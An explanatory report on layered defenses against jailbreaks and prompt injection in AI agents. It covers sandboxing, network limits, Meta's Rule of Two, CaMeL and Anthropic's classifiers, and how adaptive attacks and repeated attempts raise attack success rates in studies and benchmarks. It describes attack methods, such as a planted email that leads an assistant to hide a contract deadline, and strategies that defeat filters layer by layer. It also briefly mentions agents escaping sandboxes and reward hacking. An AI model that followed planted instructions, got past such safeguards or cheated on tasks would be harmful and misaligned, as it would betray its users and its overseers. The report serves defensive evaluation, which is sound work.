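For a given classifier, the number of false alarms users will tolerate determines the miss rate. If they will tolerate ten in 10,000 actions, the developer has to set the threshold where the false alarm rate is about 0.1% and accept the miss rate that results. A better classifier would miss fewer harmful actions at the same false alarm rate. But these figures are based on a fixed sample of five harmful actions, and an attacker who can try different versions of an action needs only one that scores below the threshold.

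### Limits that do not depend on judgment

The main response to these weaknesses is to rely less on layers that depend on judgment. David C recommends deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. These safeguards apply however persuasive the attacker is. OpenAI's enterprise guide offers a measure of the benefit, the "maximum completed effect", defined as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. A good safeguard makes that outcome less consequential even if the model is completely fooled.

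**Sandboxing.** A correctly built sandbox keeps the agent's programs from reading or changing anything outside it. Someone has to bring in the files the agent needs and decide what may come out. The agent can still damage anything inside the sandbox, and harmful code can leave it when a person accepts the agent's work. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in their own technical controls and escape, so it advises keeping the agent's workspace separate from the supporting infrastructure. Buyers should check that a sandbox exists, because a harness does not provide isolation by itself.

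**Restricted network access.** If the network blocks every destination that is not on an approved list, a hijacked agent can't send data directly to an attacker's server. But restricting access also limits what the agent can do, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes much of what makes ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's controlled network. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads for data analysis.

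Even so, OpenAI doesn't promise that data can't get out. Its help page lists the remaining risks as connected apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and new techniques. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators decide which apps stay on, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can also still distort an answer. The deterministic part of the claim therefore covers only the tools that the setting disables, and the safety of the data depends on what remains switched on.

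Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its mechanisms do not rely on AI systems that an attacker could subvert. Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. That seems a fair reading, since OpenAI says that some network features carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI holds that most users don't need the stricter setting and that people should be able to choose.

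**Withheld credentials.** OpenAI advises companies to keep passwords and keys out of the model's context, the text it works from, and to have a separate service issue short-lived credentials for one task and one resource. The agent then can't leak the keys, but it can still misuse the access the service grants, because checking a credential establishes only that the agent may enter a system, not that each action there is part of its job. Narrow credentials also cause more interruptions, since the agent must stop and ask whenever a legitimate task needs more access than they allow. Shutting an agent down may not cancel credentials already issued to other services, so security staff have to revoke those separately.

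### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these limits into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. Meta adapted the rule partly from Willison's "lethal trifecta", a warning about three abilities that together make data theft possible.

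Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions for the assistant to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack but also makes the assistant less useful.

| Property removed | How Email-Bot then works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
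| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's mail |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with the real inbox |
| Free external action | Writes only to trusted recipients, or waits for a person to approve the draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

An agent's permissions can sometimes change partway through a task. The agent might research a question on the open web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. It must not regain that ability later in the task, because it may have picked up planted instructions on the web.

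Meta writes that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks. This is true only if the designer sorts inputs, data and actions correctly. An email from a trusted friend, for example, may contain a stranger's forwarded message or come from someone who has taken over the friend's account. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false statements in an answer. It also acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It expects some popular uses to fit the rule poorly, including background tasks in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. For those uses it is researching oversight by other AI agents, which would bring back the dependence on a model's judgment that the rule was meant to reduce.

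David C quotes a simpler principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools one would give a stranger. This is easy to apply to an agent that sorts incoming mail, but very restrictive for one that is supposed to answer it using private records.

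CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, instead separates trusted instructions from untrusted data inside the agent. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the supplier's page and extracts values such as a delivery date. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and applies rules about where it may go.

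This is much like a parameterized query in which a language model fills in the blanks. If the software works correctly, text on the page can fill a blank but can't add a step to the plan. The design is less suited to tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever this email asks", and it requires someone to write the rules for each tool. A hostile page can also still supply false data, such as the wrong bank account number, which the program may copy into the right field unless a rule or a person stops it.

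None of these designs prevents an agent from misusing an action that the rules allow. An agent that may pay approved vendors up to $500 at a time can pay the wrong one $500, and can do so 40 times unless the payment system also caps the total. In their joint guidance, the six agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice rules out many of the jobs companies want agents for, including most work with customer records, contracts or money.

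## Controlled experiments: fixed attacks against attackers who adapt

Spending caps and network blocks do little against a jailbreak meant to get a harmful answer in text. Vendors rely mainly on training and filters to stop such attacks, which are the focus of many controlled experiments on layered guardrails. In some of these experiments, good filters stopped nearly all known attacks. When researchers let the attacker adapt to the defense, attack success rates usually rise, sometimes from near zero to above 90%.

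### What filters add to a trained model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide some of the best evidence that layers help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters around a Claude model, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field, such as chemical weapons. A non-expert attempting a long technical process would need many correct answers, so a trick that works on only one question is much less useful.

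The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules on what the model may discuss. For example, it allows high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Anthropic then translates, rewords and disguises these samples in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the filters on the results. If the rules change, the company can generate new samples and retrain. The output filter scores an answer while the model is still writing it and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

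To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively participated. They knew how the system was designed and could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. One report at first seemed to succeed on all ten, but it had benefited from a software error that kept sending text to the user after the filter had flagged it.

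This prototype was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a more lenient version to block questions about chemical weapons. This version reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

These results are good, but they come from different systems. Attackers who could adapt spent thousands of hours on an impractical version, while the practical version was tested against attacks written in advance. In 2025 Anthropic also invited the public to attack a version of the system. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that participants spent about 3,700 hours on it over seven days. Four of them extracted harmful answers to the eight target questions, and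 the exercise produced one fully universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the prototype test. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one with it. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%. Then adding the output filter, which caught about three quarters of the attacks that the input filter missed, reduced it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even without the filters because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters.

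*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to this system. The old output filter checked answers without the questions, so a harmful answer could look innocent. The new "exchange classifier" checks both together. Running it on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the final design starts with a probe, a very lightweight calculation on signals that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which fits the theory that layers of different kinds share fewer failures.

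| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

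A weakness counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

The reduction in cost is large and easy to verify, but it is less certain that the final system is harder to break. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could partly be luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments partway through the series of tests.

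According to a footnote, no one in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program's result therefore depended on who took part and what tools they had.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Two of the attacks that got past the older filters reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn, however, that attackers can probably find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

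### An attack designed for the whole stack

Outsiders can't take a commercial guardrail stack apart to see why it fails, so McKenzie and colleagues built a public one around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They tried six models as filters, using each to check both the input and the output. The best was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It did better than models built for filtering, such as Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard.

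The first tests used three conventional attacks, none designed with filters in mind. On a set of plainly harmful requests about weapons, one attack succeeded 99% of the time against the model without filters. Two versions of Llama Guard reduced its success rate only to 77% and 84%, while ShieldGemma reduced it to 13%. With Gemma 2 as the filter, all three attacks had a 0% success rate. An attack that targeted each layer in turn succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

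The 0% and the 71% are both accurate measurements of the same, unchanged defense. The 71% came from the best of four versions of the attack, since an attacker would be expected to try several and keep whichever works. The filters still provided some protection, since more than a quarter of the requests failed.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend strengthening layered defenses rather than abandoning them. In their paper and its plainer summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), they advise developers to hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look alike and take the same time whichever layer produces them, which may mean running every check even after an early one has flagged the request. They also advise against making the filters or closely related ones public, because attackers can practice on public copies. Training a filter on private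 data may help by making it less like the public models. They also recommend testing the whole stack with attacks designed to get past several layers.

Some evidence suggests that hiding which layer blocked an attack helps defenders. When the researchers prepared their attack on a substitute stack, without learning which layer of the real one had blocked them, it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 71% for the attack that used this information. But the two attacks also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much protection comes from secrecy alone.

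### Twelve defenses that had tested well

Many defenses besides the FAR.AI stack have failed in a similar way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defenses. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The research team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies with an interest in defenses that work.

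Several types of defense failed. Spotlighting, which marks outside text and which Microsoft had found helpful, let as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeed, but more than 95% of adapted ones. With MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that look for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

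Some defenses depend on attackers not knowing how they work, but for one of them, MELON, this secrecy helped only a little. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different user request and checks whether the agent still takes the same actions. If it does, the instructions probably came from the outside text. Automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

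Nasr and colleagues blame the way researchers test defenses. Many researchers use a public collection of attacks, and some train their defense on similar examples. A defense can learn to recognize those examples without getting better at stopping new ones. Others use a general-purpose automated attack but don't adjust it to the defense or give it much computing power. Image-recognition researchers had the same problem years earlier, when simple variations on known attacks repeatedly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

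People also remained better attackers than software. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks and defenses, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A vendor who tests only with software may therefore miss weaknesses that people would find. The researchers conclude that testing can never prove a defense robust and can at most show that strong attempts to break it failed.

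The software that scores attacks can be wrong too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. The scoring can also make a defense look worse than it is. In Anthropic's prototype test, many of the best-scoring reports scored well because the answers were very long or the questions had been reworded until they were nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers would have been much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest.

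The study has less evidence about stacked guardrails than about single defenses. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working against combined guardrails, and that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem. But they tested most of the defenses one at a time, and three of the four filters were small classifiers. The 12 defenses did not include Constitutional Classifiers. The results are a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed set of attacks, but they don't show that every stack would fail 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

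### What attackers gain by trying again

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a fixed test set allows and can learn from each failure. Two experiments from 2026 help separate the effects of these two advantages.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 office-like scenarios. In one, the defending model helps decide whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker controls the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker wins if the defender makes a forbidden decision or reveals something it should protect. After a failure, the attacker sees how the defender responded and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender has no memory of earlier attempts.

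On the first attempt, attacks never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising at that limit. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Two of these models would have had perfect scores if the test had stopped after one attempt. But the size of the gap is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers had revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The defenders also had no real tools, so the test measured their written responses rather than their actions.

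In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested defenses that need no extra training. Their layered defense marks the user's text as data, adds a reminder of the safety rules, and then has the model review its own answer in a separate context. They tested it on two small models with 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt for each request and then with an attacker who had up to ten attempts.

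| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defense had the lowest attack success rate in every column, but adaptive attacks weakened it more on Qwen than on Llama. On Llama, it reduced successful attacks by about 82% in the fixed test and 75% in the adaptive one, compared with an undefended model. On Qwen, the reduction fell from 71% to 39%. Since each model reviews its own answers, the defense is limited by that model's ability to recognize harm.

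The fixed test could also lead a buyer to choose the wrong defense. In that test on Llama, the safety reminder failed 8% of the time and Spotlighting 7%, but when attackers had ten attempts, Spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the reminder.

Most of the layered defense's advantage over Spotlighting came from the review of the answer. On Qwen in the fixed test, the two input measures together allowed 18.3% of attacks, only slightly better than Spotlighting alone, and adding the review reduced this to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues think that input defenses add little to one another because they all depend on the model obeying an extra instruction. They point out that 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting on Qwen also got past the safety reminder. This is only 13 points above what chance would predict, because the reminder failed on 60% of all the requests.

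An earlier version of the defense used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. It classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's probe carries a similar risk, since the second classifier never examines anything the probe lets through. This arrangement saves computing power, but an attack only has to fool the first check to get past both. The first check therefore has to flag far more traffic than is harmful.

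The layered defense also made the models less useful. On harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such prompts, so the increase in refusals would be smaller in normal use.

The two experiments seem to disagree about why attackers who keep trying succeed more often. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defense, a fixed prompt succeeded on 11. An attacker who could read the model's replies succeeded on 48, but one who knew only that each attempt had failed still succeeded on 41, so most of the gain came from trying again. In a smaller test by Jain and colleagues, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none in the same number of attempts.

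A likely explanation is that attackers who saw no replies in Bayoumi and colleagues' test still knew that their earlier attempts had failed and could try something different, while those without a history in Jain and colleagues' test had to start from nothing each time. If so, hiding the reasons for a refusal may help less than McKenzie and colleagues hope, at least against this kind of attacker, because a provider can't easily hide the refusal itself. But the two tests also used different models and tasks, so this is a guess.

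Both studies found that attacks that work against one model often fail against another. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, the sequences worked 67% of the time against the original model but 12% against the others. Only 7% of the attacks that worked against a defended Qwen also worked against Llama behind the same defense. A new product may therefore do well on a public collection of attacks simply because none of them were written for it.

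An average can also hide a weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, but when one password-protection scenario was repeated 60 times, Opus failed 30 times and GPT-5.4 failed 6. Gemini did well in that scenario but failed 26 times in 60 when an attacker faked authority, which almost never fooled the other two. An attacker who knows a model's weakness will choose the scenario that exploits it.

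Fixing one weakness may leave another untouched. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to trust their original instructions over later text that contradicted them. This eliminated successful attacks in two scenarios that relied on fake authority, but had no effect on password leaks. Attack success also depends on the software around the model. In a competition where every team used the same open model, it varied by 26.5 percentage points across the teams' defensive harnesses.

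### Whether the results apply to real services

The FAR.AI stack may have been weaker than commercial ones, because it used small models and its filters lacked the extensive training that Anthropic gives its own. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also made the test easier for the defense by allowing far more false refusals than a real product could.

They then adapted the same general approach to two commercial systems. They got harmful answers from Claude Opus 4 to 79 of 100 dangerous questions, and to all 100 when they allowed the questions to be reworded. They also got past several of GPT-5's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the results show that the approach can work outside a laboratory.

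Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, report that in November 2025 an automated attack got past the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier protecting GPT-5. Anthropic began testing the probe-based system on live traffic the following month, so the attack may not have faced that system.

Another objection, which has some merit, is that these attackers had unusual skill or access. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large amounts of computing power, and in some tests let the attacker see a filter's confidence score, which real services usually hide. They chose these conditions to test whether a defense could be broken, not to measure the resources needed. Davies and colleagues spent months developing their attack, and they note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with smaller budgets. They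 also observe that people routinely get around a model's safety training but struggle with dedicated classifiers. Making an attack take months instead of minutes is useful even if the attack eventually succeeds.

But some of the attacks were cheap. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing for the attack that reached 71% and about $30 for the one that reached 33%, not counting earlier experiments. Bayoumi and colleagues ran a small, freely available model as the attacker on a consumer graphics card, at about four minutes per request. An attack that took experts months to develop can become easy for others to use once someone turns it into software, so Davies and colleagues withheld some details of theirs.

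The third objection is that a real service can ban people who keep trying. Davies and colleagues needed about 660,000 queries to defeat Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 to defeat OpenAI's, on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The queries cost only $330 and $210 respectively, but they set off many flags. If a provider closed each account after a hypothetical limit of 1,000 such queries, the attacker would need about 660 accounts to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues also say Anthropic would have banned them if it had not approved their work in advance. UK AISI accordingly advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across all their traffic, because checking one conversation at a time is not enough.

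Jain and colleagues' data also suggest that models resist attacks better when they can see earlier attempts. In three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against models that started fresh each round and 31% against models that could see the previous rounds. A provider that links a user's attempts might therefore stop considerably more attacks than the headline results imply.

Bans work best against attacks that need many queries to the target, but some attacks need few. McKenzie and colleagues prepared their attack on a substitute stack, then sent the real one only 40 queries for each harmful request. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker needed at most ten. On GPT-5, monitoring flagged the conversation only after the model had given a full answer, and gaps in identity checks let the researchers start again. Bans also do little against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker may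 have no account to close and can practice on a private copy of an open-weight agent.

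## Benchmarks and system cards: how attack success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who plants an instruction on a popular web page gets another attempt each time an agent opens the page, and loses little when an attempt fails. A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since the rate for the same model can be near zero after one attempt and high after a hundred.

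Many of these rates appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Some of the best-known rates are based on attacks from public competitions that Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other partners.

### From competition to benchmark

Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models on its website. After a month-long challenge in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models. Participants tried to make the models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behavior and shared $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organizers add participants' submissions to benchmarks and leaderboards, so an attack that beat one model can become a test for later ones.

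A single competition can produce very different attack success rates. The summary of *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by Gray Swan's Andy Zou, gives both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% is presumably the share of agents that somebody broke at least once, while the 4% is the share of conversations that contained a violation.

A later contest, limited to indirect prompt injection, is better documented. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. UK AISI and several AI developers, including some whose models were attacked, sponsored the contest, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. NIST, whose AI center also took part, calls such competitions a unique way to assess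 how secure AI systems are against attackers.

The organizers wrote 41 scenarios, each with an ordinary task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action to trigger. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Other scenarios involve coding agents and agents that operate a graphical interface.

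Attackers in the competition could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because although this access makes attacks easier, a few hundred people competing for $40,000 may not find the best ones.

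An attack usually had to pass two checks. Ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it hid the attack from the user. The reply had to score above 7 on each. The website hid the models' names so that participants could not target a particular company.

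Afterward the organizers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran this fixed set against all 13 models and two others. The set contained more attacks on the weaker models, because more of those had succeeded.

None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most robust model. But attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Jain and colleagues found that attacks rarely carry over from one model to another. That may be less true of attacks that beat the hardest targets. A benchmark filled mostly with attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than a benchmark built to challenge it would.

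A successful attack did not always work again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, repeat attempts succeeded at least half the time, but far from always. Attackers can therefore improve their chances by resending identical text.

### Success within *k* attempts

Suppose a single attempt in some scenario succeeds with probability *q*, and attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

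success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

A benchmark's rate within *k* attempts is the average of this quantity over all its scenarios.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The rate rose to 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. Some rival models reached rates as high as 92%.

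If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the attack success rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The real figures are lower, most likely because some scenarios are far weaker than others. Once an attack has succeeded in a weak scenario, further attempts there don't raise the rate, and the strong scenarios may withstand many attempts. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, one failure makes another more likely because it suggests that the case is hard.

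Two invented mixtures of scenarios fit the published figures closely.

| Chance of success per attempt | Within 1 | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| 4.7% in every scenario | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 7.5% in 63% of scenarios, zero in the rest | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 7.9% in 59% of scenarios, 0.1% in the rest | 4.7% | 33.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |

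The two mixtures are almost impossible to tell apart at 100 attempts, but at 1,000 attempts one still gives 63% attack success and the other gives 85%. A curve that appears to be leveling off is therefore weak evidence that the remaining scenarios are secure, and finding out whether they are requires running the extra attempts.

The relevant column depends on the attacker. For someone who wants to get into one executive's inbox and can send 100 emails, it is the success rate within 100 attempts. A fraudster who sends one email to each of 1,000 people with similar agents can expect about 47 successes at a single-attempt rate of 4.7%. Both estimates assume that real attacks and tasks resemble those in the benchmark.

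The competition gave this model further scores, all of them accurate.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Share of all competition attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Share of the 2,679 reused attacks that succeeded | 2.5% |
| Share of scenarios that somebody broke at least once | 35% |

The first figure is low partly because it includes every clumsy or exploratory attempt. The last figure represents 13 broken scenarios out of 37, after the organizers excluded four from a trial round. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of more than 300 per scenario, so some of the 24 unbroken scenarios were probably very hard. But successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that attackers were running out of attacks that worked.

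Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that, in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a constrained coding environment succeeded 0% of the time over 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A vendor could truthfully quote only the coding result, but it would be of almost no use to a customer who wanted an agent to fill in web forms.

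### What newer models score

Scores on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 beat it in July. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

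The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence of progress, because both figures come from the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Opus 4.5's rate was 33.6% within 10 attempts. The improvement from there to 2.0% is probably large, but those two figures may come from different sets of attacks, so a ratio between them would seem more precise than it is.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded with two added safeguards on, one that scans incoming content for planted instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Sonnet 5, another Claude model, had a lower rate without the safeguards, at 0.93%.

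This supports the case for layers, but zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true share in which attackers succeed could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because someone chose them before knowing what attackers would try next. The 3.7% can't be a share of 129 scenarios, since four would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%. It is probably the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case the share of scenarios broken at least once could be higher.

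Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared, though it was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so they measure the model more than the product.

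OpenAI announced in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The failure rate is thus almost 300 times as high for indirect injection (2.87%) as for direct injection (0.01%). The indirect rate matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails and web pages.

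The two models cannot be ranked by comparing that 2.87% with Opus 5's 2.0%. Anthropic's figure allows the attacker 15 attempts. If OpenAI's figure is for single attempts, its rate within 15 independent attempts could be anywhere from about 3%, if the attack always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest, to 35%, if every scenario were equally vulnerable. The attacks also differ. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to other services, while Anthropic used Gray Swan's benchmark, an automated attacker and its own browser scenarios.

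*FrontierBreach*, a paper by the security company PromptArmor, states that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. If the claim is right, Carbon resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks that tested it. However, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss.

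### The December 2026 tracker

Running every model through the same tests avoids some of these problems. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that does this for many models. Press coverage the next day, including *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), emphasized the large differences between models and the poor results of open-weight ones.

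Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new model releases and publish the results. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical: broken within one attempt | Biological: broken within one attempt |
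|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These numbers can be used to rank the three models on these attacks. They don't show how fast the attack success rate for each model rises with repeated attempts, and the ranking could change after 50 attempts if one model has a few very weak spots and another has many slightly weak ones.

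Some of the most widely reported gaps between models are in reward hacking, in which an agent given an ordinary task cheats to complete it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates help show whether an agent can be trusted with a job, but they don't measure how well its guardrails withstand a hostile user or web page.

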